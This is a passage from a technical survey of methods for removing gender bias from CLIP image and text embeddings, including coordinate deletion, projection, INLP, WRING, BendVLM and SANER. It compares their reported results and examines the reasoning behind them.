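3. Compute cosine similarities from the remaining coordinates, about 400.

Removing some coordinates from the embeddings lowered the bias score from 0.265 to 0.206. The share of queries that found the correct image in the top ten fell from 88.0% to 86.0%. Removing more coordinates made the search much less accurate. The correct image ranked first for 46.1% of queries with 100 coordinates removed, but for only 11.3% with 400 removed.

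Wang and colleagues also compared 100 occupation names with Google Images results for men and women in those jobs. After the deletion, the average difference between the men's and women's pictures in similarity to the occupation name fell from 0.011 to 0.006. The difference grew for "doctor" and "police officer" but stayed below 0.01.

The method can miss gender information because it judges each coordinate separately. Suppose one coordinate stores $a+b$ and another stores $a-b$, where $a$ varies widely and has nothing to do with gender, while $b$ is slightly positive for men and slightly negative for women. Neither coordinate reveals much about gender by itself, but subtracting the second from the first gives $2b$, which does. CLIP's training loss doesn't favour storing gender in a few coordinates, because rotating all the image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity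 unchanged.

### Deleting directions described in words

Projection can remove a direction that runs across many coordinates. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, find the directions without any labelled images, by embedding prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". If these embeddings are the columns of a matrix $A$, the projection is

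$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top,$$

and $P_0z$ replaces each text embedding $z$. The image embeddings stay as they are. For classification and retrieval this is enough, because $(P_0z)\cdot x=z\cdot(P_0x)$ for any image $x$. Apart from rescaling, the score is the same as if one had deleted the directions from the image. But clusters and nearest neighbours among the images don't change at all.

Both prompts also describe a photo of someone, so deleting them removes that shared content along with gender. To correct for this, Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step based on pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". For a set $S$ of such pairs, they choose the matrix $P$ that minimises

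$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection and the second pulls the paired prompts together. If the columns of a matrix $D$ are the differences between the paired embeddings, the solution is

$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\,DD^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

With a single pair whose embeddings are 0.5 apart and the researchers' usual $\lambda$ of 1,000, the inverse matrix divides the component along the difference by 251 and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

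Calibration raised accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour when the task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA. For the ViT-L/14, this accuracy was 72.8% without any edit, 71.1% with plain projection and 76.1% with calibration. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 75.9%, 61.4% and 82.2%. The 61.4% may be a copying error, because the paper lists the same worst-group, average and gap results for another model on bird photographs.

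The effect on FairFace searches varied by model. For ViT-B/32, MaxSkew@1000 for gender fell from 0.206 to 0.102, which corresponds to a drop from about 61% to 55% in the more common gender's share of results. For ViT-L/14, the skew fell only from 0.206 to 0.200.

Chuang and colleagues also used the calibration matrix without $P_0$ to edit the text embeddings that guide Stable Diffusion, an image generator. People labelled the results for 20 professions not used to compute the matrix. The average share of the more common gender fell from about 83% to 76%. *BioPro* (2025) describes the same limit for plain projection, which can make the stereotyped gender less likely while leaving it more likely than the other.

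### What else a text direction contains

The embedding of a phrase can also reflect things that the phrase doesn't mention. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) compared prompts with pictures that did not contain the named object. "A photo of a camel" matched deserts without camels particularly well, and "a photo of a cow" matched pastures without cows. They found no such pattern when they compared "a photo of a dog" with forests and deserts.

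One would expect this from CLIP's training loss. By the same logic, the embedding of "a photo of a man" probably encodes some of the things that usually appear with men, such as ties. Dai and Joshi did not test this for gendered clothing, but they did compare deleting directions given by text vectors with deleting directions given by image vectors.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water was 35.7% for the worst combination of bird and background. Deleting the embedding of a text naming the background lowered this accuracy to 17.5%, while deleting the embedding of a photograph of the same kind of background raised it to 54.8%.

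For gender, they used a linear classifier that recognised blond hair in CelebA from ViT embeddings. They deleted one or two vectors from each image embedding before classifying it:

| Deleted vector | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 94.8% |
| Text: random characters | 61.7% | 94.0% |
| Text: the opposite gender | 61.7% | 93.8% |
| Text: the person's gender | 68.3% | 93.8% |
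| Photo of a bird | 58.9% | 93.8% |
| Photo of a bald person of the opposite gender | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| Photos of a bald man and a bald woman | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Photo of a bald person of the same gender | 83.9% | 87.6% |

Random characters helped as much as a text that named the opposite gender, so much of the gain from text is unrelated to gender. Deleting a vector likely has the same effect as shifting the classifier's threshold. If the deletion removes something that nearly all the portraits share, every score moves by a similar amount. The classifier then labels more portraits "blond", which raises accuracy for blond men and lowers it elsewhere.

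The bald portraits gave the best results, but they aren't pure gender directions either, because a portrait of a bald man also contains a face, a pose and lighting. The two best text and image results also require knowing each person's gender in advance. When gender isn't known, the fairest comparison is between the random text and the pair of portraits. The pair raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 18 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 8.

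### Replacing coordinates

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, returned to editing coordinates. Their method, Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), replaces coordinates instead of dropping them:

1. Train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict gender from the embeddings of FairFace portraits.
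2. Select the 50 coordinates that contribute most to the predictions.
3. Find other portraits for which the forest is unsure of the gender, and average each selected coordinate over them.
4. Put these averages in place of the selected coordinates in every new embedding.

A random forest can use combinations of coordinates, so it is less likely than Wang and colleagues' method to miss cases like $a+b$ and $a-b$. Edited embeddings also keep their original size, which captioning systems and image generators need. In a search, replacing a coordinate with the same value for every image has nearly the same effect as dropping it, because the shared value can change the images' order only through rescaling.

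The ViT-B/32 recognised men's and women's occupations in FACET at rates that differed by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and SFID reduced this gap to 10.2. It had more effect on searches of Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions, where the skew among the top 100 images fell from 0.172 to 0.074. Accuracy hardly changed in either test.

### Projecting again and again

Deleting the direction $w$ given by a linear classifier's weights makes that classifier useless, but a new classifier can often find another direction that works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the process in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier on the current embeddings and replaces every embedding $x$ with

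$$x-\frac{x\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

The rounds continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing. The aim is linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can beat always choosing the most common label. On a set of strongly gendered words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, applied INLP to CLIP in a method called Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD). SPD usually stops after a fixed number of directions, $r$, because deleting more of them also removes useful information. If the rows of $U$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited embedding is

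$$x''=x-U^\top Ux+U^\top U\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding of portraits whose gender a random forest finds hard to predict. The last term is the same for every image, so it can't restore differences between men and women along the deleted directions. It is meant to keep edited embeddings close to ordinary ones, and it raised the ViT-B/32's accuracy on FACET slightly, from 51.0% to 51.3%.

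### Reading gender from the edited FairFace embeddings

Zhao and colleagues edited the FairFace embeddings, then trained a new linear probe for each attribute to see what remained. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether an attribute can be predicted from embeddings. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time for gender, 14% for race and 11% for age group.

| Attribute removed | Method | Gender | Race | Age |
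|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Gender | SFID | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| Gender | SPD, r = 1 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Gender | SPD, r = 5 | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Gender | SPD, r = 10 | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Race | SPD, r = 5 | 94.7% | 27.5% | 59.9% |
| Race | SPD, r = 10 | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| Age | SPD, r = 5 | 94.0% | 69.6% | 30.0% |
| Age | SPD, r = 10 | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

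Gender was almost as easy to read from the embeddings after SFID as before, even though Zhao and colleagues had SFID replace 100 of the 512 coordinates, twice the number that Jung and colleagues recommend. Deleting one direction also made little difference, and after ten were deleted, the probe still did somewhat better than guessing. The embeddings must therefore hold gender in several overlapping forms, much as Meister and colleagues found for cues in photographs.

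Removing gender left race and age almost intact, but removing race or age at $r=10$ made gender much harder to predict. Removing age reduced gender accuracy more than removing gender itself did. Zhao and colleagues infer that the later directions mix several attributes, but this doesn't explain why removing gender barely affected race and age.

A difference in how much SPD deleted might explain it. The paper describes $r$ as the number of directions, but its algorithm can take one direction per category in each round, and FairFace has seven categories for race and nine for age. If $r$ actually counts rounds, the edits for race and age deleted many more directions than the edit for gender. (Removing gender can also strengthen other biases, which a method called WRING tries to avoid by rotating embeddings.)

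Zhao and colleagues also argue that coordinate methods fail because different attributes share coordinates. They selected the 100 most informative of the 512 coordinates for each attribute and counted the overlaps:

| Attributes | Shared coordinates | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 37 | 19.5 |
| Gender and age | 31 | 19.5 |
| Age and race | 20 | 19.5 |

Two random selections of 100 coordinates from 512 would share about 19.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Gender shares more coordinates with race and age than expected by chance, but age and race share only as many as expected by chance. The paper calls the overlap "severe entanglement", which fits at most two of the three pairs.

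Coordinates chosen on one dataset also transferred only partly to another. Of the 50 coordinates most informative about gender in FairFace, 24 were among the top 50 in FACET. That is far more than the five expected by chance, but about half of the coordinates replaced using FairFace would not be the best choice for FACET.

The large difference between SFID and SPD in the probe test almost disappears in search. On Flickr30K, SPD with $r=5$ reduced the ViT-B/32's skew to 0.070 and SFID reduced it to 0.074, a difference well within the margin of error. For the ResNet-50, deleting ten directions instead of five barely changed the skew (0.117 compared with 0.118), but the share of queries that returned the correct image as the top result fell from 57.0% to 55.3%.

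Editing embeddings can make search results more balanced while leaving gender easy to detect with a newly trained classifier. This is because a text query uses only the part of an image embedding that points in the query's direction, whereas a classifier can use any direction.

### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Even if a linear probe finds nothing, the embeddings may still contain gender. Take the 200 photographs from the earlier example, and suppose a model gives each of them two numbers: 1 for sports or −1 for indoors, and 1 for a man or −1 for a woman. The men's average is (0.6, 1) and the women's is (−0.6, −1). Deleting the direction between these averages leaves one number per photograph, shown here up to a common factor:

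| | Sports, men | Sports, women | Indoors, men | Indoors, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Remaining number | 1 | 4 | −4 | −1 |

The average is now zero for both genders. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, therefore gives every photograph a 50% chance of showing a man. Yet a great deal of gender information is left:

- **Clusters:** k-means with two clusters separates the positive numbers from the negative ones, so one cluster again holds 80 men and 20 women.
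- **Nonlinear classifiers:** A classifier that can learn "1 or −4 means a man" gets every photograph right.
- **Subgroups:** Among the sports photographs alone, a simple threshold between 1 and 4 separates men from women perfectly.

The probe doesn't rule out every linear classifier. Labelling everyone with a positive number a man would be right 80% of the time, but logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimises log loss rather than the number of wrong labels. Gender is therefore not linearly guarded here under Ravfogel and colleagues' strict definition.

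In practice, nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender from edited word embeddings. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg got 88.9% on embeddings edited with the 2016 method, using a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. To address this, *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers to identify what to remove.

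Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that gender may still be readable within a subgroup, such as nurses, even when it is unreadable across the whole dataset. To prevent this, they suggest training the classifier in each round on the members of one randomly chosen occupation.

A smaller edit may preserve more of the grouping. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) deletes only the direction between the two averages, as in the example. On word embeddings, this blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer nearest neighbours. Keeping the neighbours helps preserve the words' meanings, but it also keeps "nurse" close to "receptionist".

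A probe may score poorly because it had too little gender data to learn from. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied language models and found that probes separated genders almost perfectly when every sentence mentioned gender, but did much worse when few did. With a small sample, the weaker result can look like chance. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the low scores on FairFace, a large collection in which every portrait has a gender label, but it would matter in an audit of a few dozen images of nurses.

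None of the CLIP studies described here reports whether nonlinear classifiers, nearest neighbours or clusters can still recover gender after projection. Running Gonen and Goldberg's tests on the edited FairFace embeddings would be straightforward. Hong and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method made no gender errors on unedited test portraits, so repeating it after SPD would show how much of the grouping the edit removes.

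SFID and SPD learn their image edits from FairFace portraits, so the edits may leave cues such as sports fields and offices in the embeddings of whole photographs. Training on whole photographs could remove too much, because INLP deletes any direction that helps predict the gender label, including one that represents sport.

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing specific cues by a method other than projection. They used CLIP to score photographs for nearly 2,000 concepts, such as "a stove", and trained a simple classifier to recognise 200 activities from the scores. When they trained it to predict gender instead, the strongest predictors for men included "a necktie" and "a football", and those for women included "a blouse" and "a blow dryer".

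They then removed about 50 of the most gendered concepts and retrained the activity classifier, but its gender bias didn't improve. They suggest that the retrained classifier picked up gender from the remaining concepts. Setting the gendered concepts to zero without retraining reduced their measure of how much the classifier amplified the link between gender and activity, but only by at most half a percentage point, from 8.2%. Many people train new classifiers on CLIP embeddings, and each one can learn to use any gendered cues that remain after an edit.

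## How removing gender changes other associations

Removing gender from an embedding also changes how the embedding relates to race, age and the other attributes it encodes. Hamidieh and colleagues saw a hint of this in DebiasCLIP, which had the least gender bias of their four models but the most racial bias. Researchers call the problem the "Whac-A-Mole dilemma", after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. In *Wring Out the Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to projection. Gerych told MIT News, in *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"*, that with projection "you inadvertently squish everything around". The paper proposes rotating embeddings instead.

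### Shorter embeddings, larger biases

Let $v$ be the embedding of a query such as "a photo of a nurse", and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be directions of length 1 for two racial groups. Gerych and colleagues define the query's racial bias as the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$\text{bias}(v)=\frac{v\cdot d_1-v\cdot d_2}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Projection deletes the query's gender part $p$ and leaves the remainder $v-p$, which is at right angles to the gender subspace. The remainder is shorter than $v$, and cosine similarity divides by length, so whatever racial bias the remainder contains now counts for more. Substituting $v-p$ for $v$ gives

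$$\text{bias}(v-p)=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v-p\rVert}\,\text{bias}(v)+\frac{p\cdot d_2-p\cdot d_1}{\lVert v-p\rVert}.$$

The factor in front of the old bias is the old length divided by the new one, so it is above 1 whenever the query has a gender part. The last term is zero if $p$ is equally similar to both racial directions, as it is when they are at right angles to the gender subspace. Gerych and colleagues expect right angles to be common, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

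If a query of length 1 has a racial bias of 0.10 and a gender part of length 0.6, removing the gender part leaves a remainder of length $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$, and the bias rises to 0.10/0.8 = 0.125. With a gender part of length 0.3, the remainder has length 0.954 and the bias rises only to about 0.105.

If gender and race overlap, removing gender can raise or lower the racial bias. Suppose the gender part contributed 0.03 of the 0.10 racial bias. Deleting that part and dividing by the remaining length of 0.8 gives 0.07/0.8, or about 0.088, so the bias falls. If the gender part had instead offset the bias by 0.03, the result would be 0.13/0.8, or about 0.163. At a remaining length of 0.8, projection reduces the racial bias only if the deleted part contributed more than a fifth of it.

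### Rotating the gender part

Gerych and colleagues' alternative, Weighted Rotational DebiasING (WRING), also removes $p$, but puts a vector of the same length in its place:

$$v'=v-p+\lVert p\rVert\,w,\qquad w=\frac{A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}\rVert}.$$

The columns of $A$ are the group directions, each of length 1, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The vector $w$ lies in the gender subspace and is equally similar to every group. With two groups, it points halfway between the direction for men and the direction for women. WRING therefore rotates the embedding's gender part until it is equally similar to both. The embedding keeps its length, so if race is at right angles to gender, a racial bias of 0.10 stays at 0.10.

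The researchers tested this on two OpenAI models and one OpenCLIP model, using four image datasets: FairFace and CelebA for faces, Spawrious for dogs of different breeds against different backgrounds, and a fashion catalogue for clothes. In each test they removed one concept, such as gender, and measured bias on another, such as race. Their bias score for a single query is the largest gap between a group's share of the top *k* images and its share of the dataset.

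These are their average results when they took the group directions from labelled images:

| Model | Target bias, unedited | Target bias, projection | Target bias, WRING | Change in other bias, projection | Change in other bias, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

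WRING reduced the target bias about as well as projection did and hardly changed the other bias. The effect of projection varied widely, with a spread of 16 to 21 percentage points around each average. SFID, which replaces coordinates, changed the other bias by less than 5% on average but barely reduced the target bias.

The table combines results for removing gender with results for removing race, dog breed and background. When the researchers deleted gender alone, the racial imbalance in the results changed by about 2 percentage points on average, both on FairFace and on CelebA. When they used WRING instead, it changed by about half a point or less. The largest changes on faces were in gender imbalance after deleting race, about 13 points on CelebA. CelebA has no race labels, so the researchers had CLIP label people as Black or white, and those labels may reflect cues that differ by gender.

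Taking the directions from text instead had little effect on either bias. Neither method changed the other bias by more than 1% on average, but the target bias fell only slightly for one model and rose for the other two. The choice of sentences may partly explain this. For example, "A woman with long hair is smiling" is paired with the neutral sentence "A person with a beard is smiling", so subtracting the second from the first gives a direction that includes hair as well as gender.

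With image directions, WRING mostly maintained accuracy in searches for clothes, but removing colour from the OpenCLIP model lowered accuracy on tops from 81% to 63%. With text directions, removing gender from CLIP's ViT-L/14 lowered it from 60% to 32%. The paper's claim that WRING "consistently maintains accuracy" in these searches is therefore too strong.

### A scale factor cannot reorder a search

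The amplification factor cannot explain the table. A search compares every image with the same query embedding. Shortening that embedding multiplies all the similarities by the same number, so the top *k* images stay the same. The paper confirms the factor in an experiment with artificial vectors, where it measures similarities directly, but in its searches it measures who appears in the results.

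Projection can still change a ranking, because it also removes $p\cdot x$ from the score of each image $x$, which differs between images. Suppose a query's scores average 0.04 higher for women than for men, and 0.01 higher for one racial group than for another. All four combinations of gender and race are equally common, and the scores within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher-scoring racial group then makes up 67% of the top tenth of the images. Removing the gender difference raises this to 71%, even though the racial difference is still 0.01, because race now accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores.

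In the experiments, WRING left the other bias almost unchanged, even though it also removes the gender difference and so should have caused the same rise. The larger changes under projection therefore probably come from something else that projection deletes. The image directions were the average embeddings of pictures of men and of pictures of women, so projection also removes the content the two averages share, as it does with Chuang and colleagues' text prompts. WRING puts the deleted length back halfway between the two averages, where the shared content lies.

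Removing the "photo of a person" content from a query can easily change the racial mix of the results. Hausladen and Knott found that even "a photo of a person" matches some groups' faces better than others', so removing that content shifts different groups' scores by different amounts. The last term in the formula represents this shift, and Gerych and colleagues expect it to be zero in many cases. They report an average similarity of at most 0.026 between gender and race directions on the face datasets. Two averages of portrait embeddings would almost certainly be more similar than that, so the figure presumably describes directions without the shared content.

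### Deleting only the difference

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, object to projection for the same reason, since "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" both describe a doctor. Kuchlous and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.962 between "doctor" and "male doctor", so projecting "doctor" away from both gendered phrases leaves a remainder no longer than 0.27, and the amplification factor is at least 3.7. Deleting only the difference between the phrases changes the embedding much less. If the two phrases have a similarity of 0.93, the deleted part has a length of about 0.04 and the factor is below 1.001.

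Lian and colleagues' method therefore deletes only such differences. For each query, GPT-5 writes several male and female versions, and the method averages the embeddings for each gender and subtracts one average from the other. It keeps a little of the gender part, choosing the amount that minimises whichever is larger, the gender part that remains or the loss of similarity to the original embedding. A gender part of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.13. The method needs no training or labelled images, but a language model must rewrite every new query.

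Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, had already tested both kinds of deletion without describing them that way. Their method edits each query separately, because the direction from "male nurse" to "female nurse" may differ from the one between "baby boy" and "baby girl". It has two steps:

1. A language model writes gendered versions of the query. BendVLM deletes the directions from the original query to these versions, along with the embeddings of "a picture of a man" and "a picture of a woman".
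2. From a set of images with gender labels, BendVLM takes the 100 images of men and the 100 of women that best match the query. It then makes the smallest change to the query embedding that gives it the same average similarity to both sets.

If $\mu_m$ and $\mu_f$ are the average embeddings of the two sets, $\Delta=\mu_m-\mu_f$, and $z$ is the result of step 1, the paper's formula for step 2 simplifies, before rescaling, to

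$$z-\frac{z\cdot\Delta}{\Delta\cdot\Delta}\,\Delta.$$

This is another projection, but it removes only the difference between the two averages, whereas Step 1 also removes whatever the pictures of a man and a woman share.

The researchers removed gender from queries about hair colour and measured racial skew in the FairFace results:

| Edit | MaxSkew for race |
|---|---|
| None | 0.606 |
| Projection | 0.826 |
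| Projection with calibration | 0.877 |
| BendVLM, step 1 only | 0.873 |
| BendVLM, step 2 only | 0.594 |
| BendVLM, both steps | 0.837 |

(The paper lists these values as KL divergence, but its column headings must be swapped. KL divergence is an average of the logarithms whose maximum is MaxSkew, so it can't be the larger of the two.)

A skew of 0.606 means that the most overrepresented racial group appeared about 1.8 times as often as its share of the collection, and 0.826 means about 2.3 times. Gerych and colleagues blame orthogonalisation, which is a projection, but step 2 is also a projection and didn't change the racial skew on its own. The shared content is a better explanation, but it isn't certain, because the margin of error for step 2 is 0.07 and the results don't include how much gender bias step 2 removes by itself. Step 2 may have changed the racial skew less because it removed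 less gender bias.

With both steps, BendVLM greatly reduced gender skew. For negative words such as "delinquent", it lowered the MaxSkew of the ViT-B/16 on FairFace from 0.338 to 0.080, whereas ordinary projection raised it to 0.520. The test favoured BendVLM, because the labelled images came from the same dataset as the test images. Captions improved less clearly. Of 20 harmful captions hand-picked by the researchers, six became less harmful, three became more harmful and 11 stayed about the same. BendVLM also needs labelled images and a language model, which had 7 billion parameters in the experiments.

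### When several prompts compete

The amplification factor matters in zero-shot classification because each class prompt loses a different amount of length. Suppose "nurse" has a gender part of 0.6 and "doctor" has one of 0.3. After the deletion, an image has a dot product of 0.20 with the rest of "doctor" and 0.18 with the rest of "nurse". Dividing by the remaining lengths gives similarities of 0.21 for "doctor" and 0.225 for "nurse", so the model classifies the image as "nurse". Rescaling favours the occupation with the larger gender part, whether the image shows a man or a woman.

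WRING does not rescale, but it adds more of $w$ to the prompt with the larger gender part. For images similar to $w$, as most portraits probably are, this can have much the same effect as rescaling.

One of Gerych and colleagues' experiments with WRING could detect such shifts. They removed gender and had a model predict hair colour in CelebA. They then compared accuracy between groups defined by gender, and also by attributes they had not edited:

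| Method | Worst-group accuracy, gender | Gap, gender | Gap, age | Gap, skin tone | Gap, nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 78.9% | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6% | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8% | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

WRING beat projection on gender, age and nose shape, but it left a wider skin-tone gap than projection or no edit. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that WRING avoids hidden amplification. Accuracy for the worst skin-tone group fell only 1.4 points, from 86.4% to 85.0%. If the gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, more than half of the widening came from higher accuracy for the best group. The table has no margins of error and doesn't separate rescaling from the other effects of an edit, so it neither confirms nor refutes the formula.

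FairerCLIP (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) had the best worst-group accuracy for gender but the widest gaps for everything else. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as training one function to transform the image embeddings and another to transform the text embeddings. Training makes the transformed embeddings less statistically dependent on gender and more dependent on the correct answers to the task. This requires labels for gender and, in this form, for the task too. It also makes the result specific to one task, which may be why the other gaps grew so much.

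### "A photo of a female doctor"

Projection removes gender information from every text embedding, even when the user asked for a specific gender. It removes what the word "female" contributes along with what comes from a stereotype about doctors.

Hirota and colleagues tested how projection affects Stable Diffusion 2.1's ability to follow gendered prompts. They prompted it for people of a specified gender in various occupations, and human annotators labeled 100 images per prompt. The unedited generator always drew the requested gender. After projection, it often drew men for "a photo of a female doctor". Across occupations, it drew the requested gender in only 58% of images when the prompt said "female" and 79% when it said "male".

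Projection did not completely erase the word. The two percentages add up to 137, but they would add up to 100 if the male and female prompts had produced the same mix of people. The generator apparently received a weak signal and often defaulted to the gender it usually generated for the occupation, which was more often male.

Hirota and colleagues' own method, SANER (societal attribute neutralizer), trains a small network that adds a correction to text embeddings. It works from ordinary captions, such as "A woman is eating salad". A program replaces the gendered word to produce "A person is eating salad", and also writes a male and a female version. Let $h$ be the corrected embedding of the neutral sentence, and $t_f$ and $t_m$ the original embeddings of the two gendered ones. With two genders, training reduces the difference

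$$\left|\cos(h,t_f)-\cos(h,t_m)\right|.$$

Two further losses keep the corrected embeddings of the original captions close to their old values and to the matching images. Because those captions still include their gendered words, the network learns to change the embeddings of such sentences very little. A projection applies the same linear formula to every sentence, so it can't treat sentences with gendered words differently from those without them.

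With SANER, the generator produced the requested gender every time a prompt specified one. When prompts didn't specify a gender, the average share of the more common gender was 86% originally, 83% with projection and 78% with SANER, so most of the imbalance remained. In occupation searches of FairFace, SANER reduced the MaxSkew@1000 of a ViT-B/16 from 0.337 to 0.145, while projection raised it to 0.374. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, falling from 65.4% to 65.2%.

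SANER's training used 170,624 captioned COCO images with no gender labels for the people in them, but it required lists of gendered words. Like Chuang and colleagues' method, SANER leaves the image embeddings unchanged.

### Editing images and texts together

Changing only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings can also worsen the match between images and texts. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, call this "over-debiasing". They found that the two kinds of embeddings have different biases, which makes the same edit unlikely to suit both. In association tests, CLIP's image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family. The text embeddings had a strong association between gender and science, while the image embeddings had a weak one in the opposite direction.

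Their method trains a network $B$ to estimate the biased part of an embedding $x$, then replaces $x$ with $x-B(x)$. One loss aligns the biased parts of matching images and texts by comparing how similar each is to a large set of recent embeddings. Another loss takes a caption and a copy with "male" and "female" swapped, and trains both to match images in the same way after the biased part is subtracted.

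On FairFace, this lowered the gender skew of a ViT-B/16 from 0.218 to 0.080, while its ImageNet accuracy went from 68.3% to 68.1%. Chuang and colleagues' method left a skew of 0.161 and an accuracy of 65.1%. Wang and colleagues' method of dropping coordinates avoided this over-debiasing, with a skew of 0.103 and an accuracy of 68.0%, but it lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 63.4% to 59.6%.

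The joint method requires a training run on faces labeled for gender, race or age. It also works less well when removing several attributes at once. The skew for age fell from 0.657 to 0.608 when Zhang and colleagues removed age alone, but only to 0.649 when they removed age, gender and race together.

On FACET, whose photographs show whole people in ordinary scenes, the gender skew fell only slightly, from 0.478 to 0.446. This may be partly because the network learned from faces. FACET, like COCO, also contains more men than women, which keeps the score high if fairness is defined as an even split.

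### Deciding which queries to edit

A search for "a photo of a car" needs no gender correction, and correcting it anyway can only do harm. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, therefore decide for each query whether to correct it. Their program finds the best match $y^*$ for the query $q$ and compares two similarities. It corrects the query if

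$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02,$$

where $S$ is cosine similarity and $A$ is a set of descriptions or pictures of the protected groups. The correction switches on when the best match fits those groups almost as well as it fits the query.

The program then retrains the query's encoder for a few steps and resets it before the next query. It rewards images that match the query well according to a larger CLIP model. If the correction is on, it also penalises images of whichever gender is overrepresented among the top 1,024 candidates. It estimates gender from the image embeddings, using average embeddings from a labelled dataset.

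This reduced the gender skew of a ViT-B/16 on FACET from 0.478 to 0.053, far lower than with any of the methods Han and colleagues compared it with. If skew is measured against an even split, the more common gender's share of the results fell from about 81% to 53%. The program uses gender to balance the results, so it can bring the skew close to zero even in a collection with more men, but it doesn't remove gender from the embeddings. Users of a search engine may not want results balanced this way.

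Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, but most of this gain came from the larger model that supplied the rewards. With a reward model of the same size, accuracy was 68.7%, and gender skew on UTKFace fell just as much. Selecting which queries to correct clearly mattered in a test on age, where correcting every query cut ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 70.4% when the program made the selection.

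The price is speed. An ordinary query took 4.5 milliseconds, an uncorrected one under this method 111, and a corrected one 467.

The choice was easy in these tests because the program mainly had to tell people from objects. It applied the correction to more than 99% of the queries about people in UTKFace and FACET and to 0.1% of those in ImageNet. It was most likely to miss a query about people when objects or scenery dominated the best match, which is also where incidental cues are strongest. The fairness tests used neutral queries, so they don't show whether a search for "a female doctor" would still return women. They also don't show how balancing gender affects the racial mix, because Han and colleagues corrected and measured one attribute at a time.
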